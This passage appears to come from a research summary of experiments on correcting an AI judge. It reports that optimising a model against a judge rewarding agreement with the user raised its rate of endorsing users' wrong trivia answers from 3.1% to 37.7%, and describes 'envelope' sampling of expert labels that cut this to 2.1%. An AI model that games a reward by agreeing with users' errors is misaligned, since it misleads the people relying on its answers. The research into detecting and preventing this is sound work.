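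A second experiment isolated the effect of the labels by calculating the optimal policy exactly instead of training one. After a user stated a wrong answer to a trivia question, a model had to choose between that answer and the correct one. It initially chose wrongly 3.1% of the time. Optimising it against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on answers from the initial model, but fell to 2.1% with 256 labels from the envelope.

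Envelope sampling needed about 450 draws to cover all 116 possible answers, while sampling from the initial model needed more than 14,000. This ratio of about 31 is close to one divided by the initial model's error rate, as the researchers' theory predicts.

Better sampling can't reveal unsound intermediate steps if experts mark only final answers. The experts would have to check the steps too, but the corrected judge could still give one score at the end.
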